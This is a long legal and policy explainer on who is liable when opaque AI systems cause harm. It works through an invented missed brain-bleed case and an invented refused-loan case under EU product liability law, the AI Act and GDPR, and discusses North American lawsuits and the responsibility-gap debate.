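# Liability and trust in AI decisions that nobody can fully explain

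## What makes an AI decision unexplainable, and what "trustworthy" is taken to mean

An AI system is opaque, or a "black box", when its designers and users cannot fully follow how it gets from input to output. Most systems that learn from large amounts of data are opaque to some degree, and organisations use them to read medical scans, score borrowers and sort job applications. When such a system makes a mistake that harms someone, its opacity makes it harder to settle liability, meaning who must compensate that person, because a court usually wants to know how the harm came about. It also makes it harder to settle questions of trust, meaning what grounds anyone had for relying on the output. The European Commission's *AI Act*, a public guide to the EU law of that name, gives this difficulty as a reason for legislating. It says that often nobody can find out why a system produced a decision,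 so it may be hard to tell whether someone lost a job or a benefit unfairly.

In one invented case, a man goes to an emergency department with a headache after a fall and has a CT scan of his head. The hospital runs software that estimates the probability of bleeding in the brain for every scan, and his gets a low one. The radiologist, working through a long list, agrees that the scan looks clear. The man goes home with a bleed that leaves him disabled. In a second invented case, a woman applies to a bank for a loan. The bank buys credit scores from an outside company, and hers is just below the bank's cut-off. The loan officer sees only the score and refuses her.

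The provider is the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name. In the hospital case this is the software firm, and in the loan case it is the scoring company. The hospital and the bank are deployers, organisations that use a system in their work. The radiologist and the loan officer are professional users, who receive the system's output and act on it. The patient and the loan applicant are the affected persons, who did not choose the system and may not know it exists.

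### Three sources of opacity

Jenna Burrell's 2016 article, which much of the later literature follows, distinguishes three things that can keep people from knowing how an algorithm reached its result: deliberate secrecy, the reader's lack of technical training, and the complexity of the learned model. The distinction is useful because each has a different remedy.

The scoring company may know how its score works but keep the method secret, since competitors could copy it and applicants could game it. A contract, a regulator or a judge can require disclosure, but a loan applicant who receives the whole model still cannot read it. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, stress Burrell's point that opacity depends on the user as well as on the system, so the same model can be clear to an engineer and opaque to a loan officer.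 An expert witness can explain the model to people who cannot read it, but hiring one costs money.

Complexity is the obstacle that neither disclosure nor expertise removes. Wood and Rebera distinguish two kinds of opacity that it causes. A system is opaque "in practice" when a competent person could understand each piece of it but could not work through them all, because there are too many connections or because the developer retrains the model every few weeks, before a review can be finished. It is opaque "in principle" when no human is in a position to understand it at all, for instance because its layers have no meaning that anyone can identify. They hold that virtually every system trained on large datasets is opaque in both ways. The label "in principle" is too strong for some of the reasons they give. One is that the underlying mathematics may not be known yet, which could change,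 though that possibility makes little difference to a patient or a judge today.

Many automated decisions can be explained. Wood and Rebera exclude from their argument systems that programmers write as explicit rules, and some small learned models, because people can follow them. A scorecard that adds points for income and subtracts them for missed payments is an interpretable model, simple enough for a person to follow the whole calculation. If the bank had used one, the loan officer could have read the reason for the refusal from the scorecard.

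### Eleven numbers and no reason

A neural network is a set of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes the sum on. A training procedure, rather than a person, sets the weights by adjusting them repeatedly until the outputs fit a collection of past cases.

Here is an invented neural network for the loan decision, far smaller than any lender would use. It has three inputs, each scaled from 0 to 1: the applicant's income $a$, her existing debt $b$, and the time she has lived at her address $c$. Two units in the middle feed a final score $s$, and the bank lends if $s$ is above zero.

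$$h_1 = \max(0,\ 1.2a - 0.8b + 0.5c - 0.1)$$

$$h_2 = \max(0,\ -0.7a + 1.5b + 0.9c - 0.6)$$

$$s = 1.4h_1 - 1.1h_2 + 0.2$$

The applicant has $a = 0.4$, $b = 0.6$ and $c = 0.5$. That makes $h_1 = 0.15$ and $h_2 = 0.47$, so her score is $0.21 - 0.517 + 0.2 = -0.107$, and the bank turns her down. Nothing here is secret, since all eleven numbers are on the page, and the calculation takes only school arithmetic.

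She did not get the loan because the second unit took 0.517 off her score. But that unit does not stand for anything. Its output rises with debt and time at the address and falls with income, only because that combination helped to fit old loans. For her, more time at the address adds to the score through the first unit ($1.4 \times 0.5 = 0.70$ per unit of $c$) but takes away more through the second ($1.1 \times 0.9 = 0.99$), so living longer in one place lowers her score. For a neighbour with $a = 0.7$, $b = 0.2$ and the same $c$, the sum inside the second unit is negative, so that unit outputs zero and longer residence raises the score. Whether a settled address helps or hurts an applicant therefore depends on which units are active. That describes the calculation accurately, but a loan officer could hardly give it as a reason, and the applicant could hardly dispute it.

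A network this small can still provide useful information. If her income figure were 0.45 instead of 0.40 and nothing else changed, the score would be just above zero. She might well want to know this because it shows what would have changed the result, though it doesn't explain why a sensible lender would set the threshold there.

Even this kind of tracing by hand becomes impossible as networks grow. Two units have at most four combinations of active and inactive, but twenty units, with at least as many inputs, can have over a million, each with its own effective formula. Wing (2020), in *Trustworthy AI*, describes a deep neural network, crudely as she admits, as a complex structure of if-then-else statements that a human would be unlikely ever to write. The inputs to the hospital's software are also harder to interpret than the income and debt used in the credit score. A single slice of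 a CT scan is typically a grid of 512 by 512 brightness values, and none of those quarter of a million inputs means anything to a radiologist on its own.

### Trust, and the words that get confused with it

Trust is a person's attitude of relying on something and expecting it to do what it should. Trustworthiness consists of the properties of a system, and of the people who run it, that make trust in it warranted. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (Baltes, Speith and colleagues, 2025) reviewed how several disciplines use the two words and found that philosophers and psychologists agreed on this distinction. A survey in which radiologists report high trust in a scan reader is therefore evidence of their attitude, not of the scan reader's trustworthiness. People rely on a system when they act on its output, whether or not they trust it. A loan officer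 may rely on a score she privately distrusts because the bank's procedure requires it. The paper points to something similar among programmers, many of whom doubt the accuracy of AI assistants but use them anyway.

Psychologists call trust badly calibrated when it doesn't match what a system can do. Too much trust leads to misuse, and too little leads to disuse. Philosophers call trust unjustified when it lacks good evidence. Baltes and colleagues explain that a person's trust can have either fault without the other. For example, a hospital that buys bad software because of a forged test report has justified but badly calibrated trust. If it instead picks a good product at random, its trust is well calibrated but unjustified. The evidence matters a great deal in judging whether a deployer was careless, so choosing a good product by luck should not help the hospital's case much.

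Some philosophers doubt that the word "trustworthy" applies to machines. Most of them treat trust as reliance plus something extra, often the possibility of betrayal, and a ladder that breaks has not betrayed anyone. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who sat on the EU's expert group on AI, called "trustworthy AI" conceptual nonsense and accused companies of using the phrase to look ethical. Others have adapted theories of trust to fit AI systems. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch raised a more practical objection to the expert group's draft. Its *'Trustworthy AI' is not an appropriate framework* asks what "trustworthy" adds to "reliable" or "ethical", and whether the AI is supposed to be trustworthy, or the people behind it, or both. For questions of liability, "both" is the only workable answer, because software cannot pay compensation. That answer also weakens Metzinger's objection, since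 a software firm or a hospital can betray a patient.

Accuracy is the share of a system's outputs that are correct on a given set of cases. Reliability is continued correct performance over time and under the conditions of actual use. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), makes much the same distinction and adds that an accuracy figure should always come with a realistic test set and take account of the kind of error. For example, if 50 scans in 1,000 show a bleed, software that never raises an alarm is right 95 per cent of the time but misses every bleed. Software that scores well on last year's scans may do worse when the hospital buys a new scanner, a failure of reliability that the old accuracy figure would not reveal.

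An explanation is an account of how or why an output came about. For an interpretable model, it can be the calculation itself. For an opaque system, it is usually post-hoc, meaning that a separate method produces it afterwards, and its faithfulness is how closely it matches what the model actually computed. NIST uses the terms differently. In its usage, transparency concerns "what happened" in the system, explainability concerns "how" it made the decision, and interpretability concerns "why", including what the output means to the user. A system can therefore be "interpretable" in NIST's sense even if nobody can follow its calculation.

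Traceability, a weaker property than any of these, is the ability to reconstruct from records which system, version, data and people produced a decision. The bank might be able to show that version 4.2 of its scoring system ran on the applicant's file on Tuesday and that a named officer signed the refusal, without knowing why the score was low. Such records can be more useful than an explanation for settling who is responsible.

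### What official texts mean by "trustworthy AI"

Three definitions of trustworthy AI recur in policy and contracts. The oldest comes from the expert group on which Metzinger sat. According to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), such AI should be lawful, ethical and robust, and should meet seven requirements: human agency and oversight; technical robustness and safety; privacy and data governance; transparency; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; societal and environmental well-being; and accountability. In July 2020, the group turned the requirements into a self-assessment checklist for developers and deployers.

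NIST's voluntary risk management framework, now under revision, also lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. The others build on the requirement that a system be "valid and reliable", meaning it does its intended job and keeps doing it. NIST also wants systems to be safe, withstand attacks and mishaps, protect privacy, and treat people fairly by keeping harmful bias in check. The remaining two characteristics are accountability with transparency, and explainability with interpretability. The notice on NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) reports that the White House told the institute in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. None of those instructions concerns accuracy, explainability or accountability.

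The international standards bodies ISO and IEC define trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way" in *Trustworthiness* (2022). An advisory group of their joint committee on information technology, ISO/IEC JTC 1, collected definitions and distilled the common elements into this one. A separate standard on AI terms, ISO/IEC 22989, repeats it and lists what trustworthiness includes. Holistic AI, a company that sells AI governance software, reproduces that list: reliability, availability, resilience, security, privacy, safety, accountability, transparency, integrity, authenticity, quality and usability.

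| | EU expert group | NIST | ISO/IEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | One item under technical robustness and safety | Contributes to "valid and reliable", the necessary base for everything else | Not on the list in ISO/IEC 22989 |
| Explainability | Part of transparency; explanations should suit the person receiving them | A characteristic of its own, together with interpretability | Not on the list |
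| Accountability | A requirement of its own, including audits and redress | Joined with transparency and related to all the other characteristics | On the list |

None of the three treats accuracy as sufficient for trustworthiness. NIST comes closest to giving accuracy priority, yet it still lists accurate but opaque systems as undesirable, along with secure but unfair ones. Whether opacity makes an accurate system undesirable is still disputed in philosophy and medicine. NIST's reason is that, although a transparent system may also be inaccurate or unfair, opacity makes it difficult to detect these faults and to keep checking for them as the system changes.

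The definitions of accountability differ more than the table suggests. The EU group wants accessible redress for people harmed by a system. An online glossary of ISO terms, *What is Trustworthiness characteristics matrix?*, gives a definition from a 2020 ISO/IEC report, which defines accountability as the property that an entity's actions can be traced uniquely to that entity. This is close to traceability, and a bank could meet that definition fully without owing the refused applicant anything.

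Because it includes the word "verifiable", the ISO definition is the hardest of the three for opaque systems to meet, although it looks the emptiest. A provider can verify a scan reader's accuracy by testing it, without examining how the model works. If the patient and the hospital expect only correct results, an opaque system can meet the definition. If a loan applicant expects a reason, and nobody can check that the stated reason is the real one, the system fails the definition however well it predicts defaults. The definition does not specify whose expectations count when the bank's and the applicant's differ.

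These texts also don't set a minimum level of trustworthiness. ISO's survey (2020) treats explainability as one approach to establishing trust, lists accuracy and reliability among the things to assess and achieve, and puts levels of trustworthiness outside its scope. NIST leaves thresholds to human judgment. European standards bodies are now drafting something more concrete. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes a separate part on accuracy, with requirements for organisations that put AI systems on the market.

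### Two kinds of liability, and the EU AI Act

Falling short of such a definition does not by itself make anyone liable. Under fault liability, a person owes compensation only for harm caused by careless or unlawful conduct. The patient would have to show that the hospital, the radiologist or the software firm fell below the standard of care, and that this caused his injury. Opacity hides the mistake, but it can also support his claim. Wood and Rebera note that using an unpredictable system may itself be negligent if the user can foresee the danger. Under strict liability, carelessness does not matter, so a firm that took every reasonable precaution can still have to pay. The usual example is product liability, where the injured person must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect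 or that the law requires.

The EU AI Act sets out what providers and deployers must do before and during use, and regulators enforce it. Its stated aims include promoting "human-centric and trustworthy" AI, but its list of definitions has no entry for "trustworthy". The European Commission's guide describes four levels of risk. The highest level covers nine banned practices, such as social scoring. High-risk systems come next and carry the strictest duties short of a ban, followed by limited-risk systems and then everything else.

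Both running cases are high-risk under the Act. Credit scoring is among the sensitive uses listed in Annex III. Annex I lists product laws, including the law on medical devices. An AI system is also high-risk if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of one, and the law requires an outside body to assess the product. Software that looks for brain bleeds would normally meet these conditions.

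The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its first bans have applied since February 2025 and most of its remaining provisions since 2 August 2026, but the high-risk duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products of Annex I. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives the earlier dates as 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, so the delay is sixteen months for the credit score and twelve for the scan reader. The legislators' reason was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. If the patient or the loan applicant is harmed today, they cannot point to a breach of those duties.

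If a provider has lawfully put even one unit of a model on the market before the relevant date, further units of the same type and model are exempt from the high-risk duties until the design changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A credit-scoring system that its provider retrains every month could lose the exemption if retraining counts as a significant design change.

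## Working out who is liable before the system is used

A hospital or a bank can work out much of its legal exposure before it starts using an opaque system. Liability for a mistake depends largely on who built the system, who has changed it since, and what kind of harm it caused. A court can often establish these facts without knowing why the system produced a given output.

For manufacturers, the main EU rules are in the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive. It replaces a 1985 directive that did not mention software, so lawyers disagreed about whether a computer program was a product. Article 4 of the new directive settles this by including software in the definition of a product. How the software is delivered makes no difference, as Nicolas (2026) notes of the German version in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*. The hospital's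 scan reader is therefore a product whether it runs on the hospital's own machines or over the internet. Free and open-source software is exempt if it is developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

The new rules cover only products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The 1985 rules still govern older products, so if the hospital bought its scan reader in 2024, the patient would have to rely on them. A major update might bring the scan reader under the new rules. Under Article 17, a "substantial modification" restarts the ten-year period after which claims expire, which suggests that the modified version counts as a new product, but Article 2 does not settle the point. For simplicity, we will assume that both the hospital and the bank start using newly released systems in 2027.

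### Providers and the makers of component models

The Directive makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products. A company is a manufacturer if it develops or produces the product, has someone else design or make it, or presents itself as the maker by putting its name or trademark on it. A medical supplier that buys a scan reader from a start-up and sells it under its own brand is therefore liable as if it had written the code. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) applies the same rule to companies that sell own-brand AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks for a user.

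Anyone who develops a product for their own use also counts as a manufacturer. This would normally include a hospital group whose data scientists build a scan reader in-house. A public hospital might argue that it never put the software "into service", because the definition requires first use in the course of a commercial activity. Courts will have to decide in which cases that argument succeeds.

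Many providers build on models they did not train. If the software firm based its scan reader on another company's image model, that company is also strictly liable if a defect in its model made the scan reader defective and the firm carried out or agreed to the integration. The firm remains liable for the whole product, including the image model. It is still liable if the image model was free and came from volunteers, who are themselves exempt.

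Under Article 11, the maker of a component escapes liability if it proves that the fault lies in the design of the finished product or in the instructions it received from that product's manufacturer. The company behind the image model would probably argue that its model was sound until the software firm trained it further on head scans. Further training can change weights throughout a network, so it may be impossible to tell which company's work caused the software to overlook a certain kind of bleed. This opacity hurts the component maker because it has the burden of proof.

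If the manufacturer is based outside the EU, the patient can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. If there is neither, he can sue a fulfilment service provider, a company that stores and dispatches goods for others. As a last resort, he can ask a distributor to name a responsible company in the EU or its own supplier, and the distributor becomes liable if it fails to do so within a month. Denmark's draft law would go further, according to the law firm Covington, by making distributors liable unless they can show that nobody was negligent, including companies further up the supply chain.

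### Hospitals, banks and the people who use the output

Using a defective product does not make a hospital liable under the Directive. The patient needs another ground, usually fault. He could argue that the hospital chose the software carelessly, failed to train its staff, or ignored warnings that the software was missing bleeds. In many countries he could also sue for breach of the treatment contract. The hospital is also normally liable if its employees are careless.

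However, a deployer can become liable as a manufacturer. Under Article 8, this happens to anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it into service. Where product safety rules define "substantial", their definition applies. Otherwise, a change is substantial if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or raises the level of risk.

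If the scan reader has a setting for how readily it raises an alarm, a hospital that changes it within the range the provider allows has probably not modified the product, because the provider foresaw the change. A hospital that retrains the model on its own scans without the provider's consent faces a much greater risk of liability. It could still avoid liability by proving that the defect lies in a part its modification did not affect. That defence makes sense for a car with new brakes and an old steering column, but retraining a neural network may change every weight, so there may be no unaffected part.

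The radiologist is liable only if he was at fault, which courts judge by comparing his conduct with what a reasonably competent radiologist would have done. If the bleed was plainly visible, missing it may be negligent whatever the software reported. If it was faint, the patient will find it harder to show that the radiologist should have overruled a low probability from a system the hospital told him to use. His employer or its insurer usually pays any compensation.

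Wei and co-authors (2025) argue that explainability shifts liability between the maker of a medical AI system and the doctor who uses it. The argument has some merit. If the scan reader marked the region it had examined, and the mark was on the wrong side of the skull, a radiologist who accepted the result would look careless. A radiologist given only a probability would have no such warning. A maker might therefore add explanations partly to make it easier to blame the doctor.

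The argument has limits. A radiologist can read the scan himself, so his duty to look at it does not depend on an explanation from the software. An explanation matters more to the loan officer, who has only a number. It can also count against the provider, because courts consider a product's presentation when they assess whether it is defective, and a convincing but false explanation could have misled the doctor. Most importantly, under Article 13 a mistake by a third party, such as the radiologist, does not reduce a manufacturer's liability to the patient. In the EU, then, better explanations may affect whether the patient can also sue the doctor and how the defendants divide the damages between them, but they do not reduce what the manufacturer owes the patient if the software was defective.

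### Running both cases through the rules

The European Parliament and Council limited compensation to three kinds of damage: death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm; damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used only for professional purposes; and the destruction or corruption of data not used professionally. Compensation also covers material losses that result from such damage, such as lost earnings after an injury. National law determines whether it covers pain and suffering.

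The patient's brain injury is on the list, but he must still prove that the software was defective, and one wrong output may not be enough. Article 7 requires courts to consider all the circumstances, including the product's foreseeable use and any ability to keep learning after release. For a product "whose very purpose is to prevent damage", they must also consider any failure to prevent it. That helps the patient if the court accepts that a scan reader has this purpose.

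The firm will answer that no scan reader finds every bleed. If its instructions state that the software misses 6 bleeds in 100, and the software missed the same share at the hospital, the firm would argue that nobody was entitled to expect better. But the patient never saw those instructions, and the test is the safety that "a person" is entitled to expect, not the safety the buyer agreed to. His case would be much stronger if the software missed 6 per cent of bleeds overall but half of those in patients taking blood thinners. A better later version would not by itself prove that the old one was defective.

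The claim over the refused loan fails earlier. The credit score comes from software, the scoring company is the software's manufacturer, and the applicant is a natural person, as the Directive requires. But she has lost money or an opportunity, and the Directive's list of compensable damage includes neither. Even if the refusal made her clinically depressed, she would have to argue that a credit score can be unsafe, which stretches the idea of a defect considerably.

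| Possible defendant | Missed bleed | Refused loan |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Strict liability if the software is defective | Data protection or fault law; discrimination law in some countries |
| Maker of a component model | Strict liability if its model made the software defective | Usually no practical claim |
| Deployer | Fault or contract; strict liability if it built or substantially modified the software | Data protection, discrimination or fault law |
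| Professional user | Fault, with the employer usually paying | Personal liability unlikely |

The Directive leaves the applicant's other legal rights intact. Under Article 82 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, she can claim compensation for financial or non-material damage caused by a breach of the regulation. She may be able to sue the scoring company as well as the bank. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. But the court also held in 2023, in *Österreichische Post*, that a breach does not entitle anyone to compensation unless it caused actual damage. And if the score was a bad prediction from correct data that the company used lawfully, the company may not have breached the GDPR.

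EU law also forbids lenders to discriminate by sex or by racial or ethnic origin, and the applicant need not prove intent. If the bank counts a short time at an address against people, and most of those affected belong to one ethnic group, it must justify using that factor. Without evidence of such a pattern, the applicant must rely on national fault law, and several legal systems rarely let people recover purely financial losses from someone they have no contract with. The European Commission has withdrawn a proposal that would have helped with some fault claims over AI. Members of the European Parliament disagreed in October about reviving such rules, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

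### If nobody could have discovered the defect

One of several defences Article 11 gives manufacturers is that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on the market. This defence is weak for software, because it fails if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within the manufacturer's control. Control includes the mere ability to supply updates, which most software firms keep for years.

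The development risk defence matters most for opaque systems. A manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that "the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This doesn't excuse all behaviour that nobody can explain, because a defect can be discovered without being explained. A tester who runs 5,000 scans through the software and finds that it misses thin bleeds along the skull has discovered a defect, even if no engineer can say which weights are responsible.

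The word "objective" also matters because a manufacturer's own circumstances do not lower the standard. In *Commission v United Kingdom* (1997), which concerned a similar defence in the 1985 directive, the Court of Justice held that the standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, not what is usual in the industry. A small firm therefore cannot plead that it lacked the staff to read the research. The new wording also covers the period after sale in which the product was within the manufacturer's control. If researchers publish the failure in 2028 and the patient's scan takes place in 2029, a firm that could have sent out an update will struggle to defend itself by showing that nobody knew of the failure in 2027, although the word "or" between the two periods leaves some room for argument.

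In the English case *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), the defendants knew that some donated blood carried hepatitis C but for a time had no test to show which bags were infected. The High Court held that the defence was unavailable once the risk was known. A software firm is in a similar position, because it knows that its scan reader will miss some bleeds but not which ones. The judgment does not bind EU courts, but its reasoning would make the defence useless against claims over ordinary errors. The firm would do better to argue that an error rate it had disclosed is not a defect.

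The defence is most plausible for a failure so rare or strange that no reasonable test would have revealed it. Suppose the software fails on one scan in 10,000, when an unusual dental implant distorts the image in a particular way. A tester would need about 30,000 representative scans for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the failure at least once. The firm could argue that nobody could have discovered it. The patient could answer that collecting 30,000 scans is expensive but requires no new science, and that Article 11 refers to knowledge and contains no exception for cost. His answer seems to fit the text better, though a judge might hesitate to expect a firm to search for every possible failure. The defence would be stronger if the implant came on the market after the firm could no longer update the software.

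Article 18 allows member states to depart from this defence. They may keep existing rules that make companies liable for undiscoverable defects if they notify the Commission by 9 December 2026. New rules of this kind must be limited to specific kinds of product, serve the public interest and be proportionate. The state must also normally wait up to six months for the Commission's opinion. Finland intends to keep its long-standing exclusion of the defence. Covington lists nine states that have kept the defence or propose to: Croatia, Cyprus, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Germany, Hungary, the Netherlands, Slovakia and Sweden. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that Hungary restricts the defence for medicinal products and that Germany has an exception for genetic engineering. Neither exception would help a patient harmed by a scan reader. The same man could therefore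 win his claim in Helsinki and lose it in Berlin. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns that such differences may lead to forum shopping, where claimants choose the country whose law suits them best.

### How far the member states have got

The patient cannot use a directive against a company until it becomes national law, and the deadline for this one is 9 December 2026. In August, Reed Smith reported that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, twelve states had drafts, and seven had taken first steps. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress, and the Drug & Device Law Blog (2026) still listed all five that way in September.

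Germany has since finished its law too. *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Hausding, 2026) gave 8 October as the date of the vote in the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, and Nicolas confirmed on 1 December that the law had passed and would apply from 9 December. At least four of the 27 states are therefore ready, and a few others may have finished theirs during the autumn.

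If a country misses the deadline, the patient cannot rely on the Directive to sue the software firm there, because EU directives do not directly impose duties on private companies. He would have to persuade a court to interpret existing national law in line with the Directive, or sue the state for its delay. A hospital with sites in several countries may therefore face different rules at different sites in 2027.

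### Three disputes in North America

Courts in the United States and Canada have already heard cases in which companies blamed the software, the user or the customer. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a man whose grandmother had died asked the airline's website chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot wrongly told him he could apply for the discount after travelling. Air Canada refused the refund and, as British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal understood its argument, suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In February 2024, the tribunal rejected this argument and found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation because it had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. The tribunal awarded the man about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees, and Air Canada said it would comply.

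The decision does not bind other courts and concerned a small sum, but the reasoning is hard to fault. The tribunal did not ask how the chatbot had produced the false answer. The airline had put the chatbot on its website, which gave the correct rule on another page. Moffatt also recovered a purely financial loss, which the loan applicant could not do under the Product Liability Directive. He had dealt directly with the airline and relied on information from its website, whereas she has had no dealings with the scoring company.

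*Benavides v. Tesla* concerned a fatal crash in April 2019 involving Autopilot, Tesla's driver assistance system. According to *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 快科技, George McGee was using Autopilot at about 62 miles per hour when he bent down to pick up his phone. His Model S ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami held Tesla 33 per cent responsible and awarded about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages against the company.

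The judge refused to set the verdict aside in February 2026, according to the technology site IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026), and the case went to a federal appeals court. On 9 July, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief asking that court to overturn the verdict or limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. Tesla's part of the compensation is $43 million, so the limit would be about $129 million. Tesla has settled other cases, including one over a fatal crash into a parked fire engine, as *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial* (Lambert, 2026) reported in September.

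The jury held Tesla liable even though the driver had been careless, but his share of the blame reduced the compensation the company owed. There would be no such reduction in the EU, where Article 13 of the Directive makes the manufacturer of a defective car liable to the victims for full compensation and leaves it to recover any contribution from the driver. But the Directive doesn't provide for punitive damages, which made up most of the Miami award.

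*Mobley v. Workday* is closer to the refused loan. Workday sells software that employers use to handle job applications. Derek Mobley sued in 2023, and *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening* (Hale, 2026) reports his allegation that the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs. He says it discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled. Workday did not employ anyone who rejected him, so the case depends on whether a provider can be liable for discrimination when its customers make the decisions. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin allowed him to proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, since they had allegedly given its software the task of rejecting some applicants.

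*Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Judge Lin refused to dismiss further claims against Workday. Workday had argued that California's civil rights law did not apply. Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says* reports that a judge found this argument "odd" because it would seem to subject a Californian company to the laws of every other state and country.

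The latest dispute is over whether applicants can sue as a group. More than 15,000 people have joined the age discrimination claim, which the court provisionally allowed to proceed collectively in May 2025. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the judge to break up that group and to refuse nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises both filings. Workday calls itself a vendor that "made none of the decisions they challenge". It adds that two different companies built the three features at issue, that each customer configures them, and that there is no evidence its AI scored the people in the age claim. If the judge agrees, each applicant may have to show which feature processed which application, which few could afford even if the agency theory is right.

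### The argument that nobody is responsible

The philosopher Andreas Matthias gave the most influential argument that learning machines leave nobody responsible for some harms. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), he starts from the usual view that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they can know how it will behave and have some control over it. A learning machine's behaviour depends on its experience as well as its design, so in some cases neither its manufacturer nor its operator can predict or control it. Matthias argues that it would be unjust to hold them responsible in those cases, so society must either give up such machines or accept a gap that its traditional ideas of responsibility cannot fill.

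If the argument is about compensation, strict liability largely answers it. A manufacturer can be required to pay for harm caused by an output it could not predict or control. It chose to sell the product, profits from the sales, and can spread the cost of injuries across its customers through the price. A maker of fizzy drinks, for example, need not have foreseen which bottle would explode to be liable for the injury. Fault liability can also fill part of the gap. The hospital can foresee that the software will misread some scans, even if it cannot foresee which ones, and can provide a second check. Matthias's premise is too strong if it requires people to foresee the exact event.

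Lawmakers have also begun to rule the argument out directly. Since January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation or foreseeability, so the law doesn't make them automatically liable.

Blame is harder to settle. John Danaher, in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), argues that after a serious harm people look for someone who deserves punishment, and that with autonomous machines there may be no such person. Compensation from the software firm's insurer would not change this. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), distinguish blame from other things that can be lost, including people's ability to explain their decisions to others. The loan officer has lost that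 ability, even if she did nothing wrong. Daniel Tigard replies in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) that people have several ways of holding one another responsible, which are flexible enough to cope with learning machines. On his view, the bank could still answer for its decision to use the score. That seems right, but explaining why the bank chose to use the score would not tell the applicant why she was refused.

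The two running cases suggest that Matthias found a real problem but put too much weight on unpredictability. Nobody can fully predict the system that missed the bleed, yet the patient has several possible defendants. The loan applicant may have none if the bank and the scoring company both acted lawfully. She would be no better off with a perfectly predictable but inaccurate scorecard, because lawmakers chose not to compensate purely financial losses under the Directive.

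### Contract terms and insurance

Providers often try to move liability to their customers by contract. Article 15 of the Directive bars contract terms that limit or exclude the manufacturer's liability to the injured person, so a notice in the scan reader's manual that "the clinician is solely responsible" would not defeat the patient's claim. The Directive still lets the software firm and the hospital agree who bears the final cost. They usually do this with an indemnity, a promise by one side to reimburse the other for certain claims, and a cap on what each can owe.

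Suppose the patient wins €2 million, and both the firm and the hospital are liable to him for the whole sum. The hospital pays €120,000 a year for the software, and the contract caps the firm's liability to the hospital at one year's fees. If the patient collects from the hospital, the hospital can recover at most €120,000 from the firm and loses at least €1.88 million. If he collects from the firm, the firm must pay in full and then try to recover a share from the hospital, whose own liability may or may not be capped. Unless the contract covers both cases, how much each party ends up paying may depend on which one the patient sues. A cap may also be invalid under national law if it is unfair or protects a party from its own gross negligence.

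Providers and their suppliers have similar arrangements. Where several companies are liable under the Directive for the same damage, the patient can claim the full amount from any one of them, and the company that pays can then seek contributions from the others. However, if the maker of the image model was a micro or small enterprise when it put the model on the market, the software firm may waive by contract its right to recover from that maker. Covington noted in August that the German and Slovak drafts left out this exception. The German government considered it unnecessary because ordinary contract law already permitted such waivers.

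Contract terms matter much more for losses the Directive doesn't cover. JPMorgan, for example, leaves losses caused by its AI agent with the client, according to ActuIA. Article 15 doesn't prevent this, because lost money is not on the Directive's list of damage. A bank that buys credit scores is in the same position as JPMorgan's client. If it wants the scoring company to pay for discrimination or data protection claims from refused applicants, it has to negotiate that before signing the contract.

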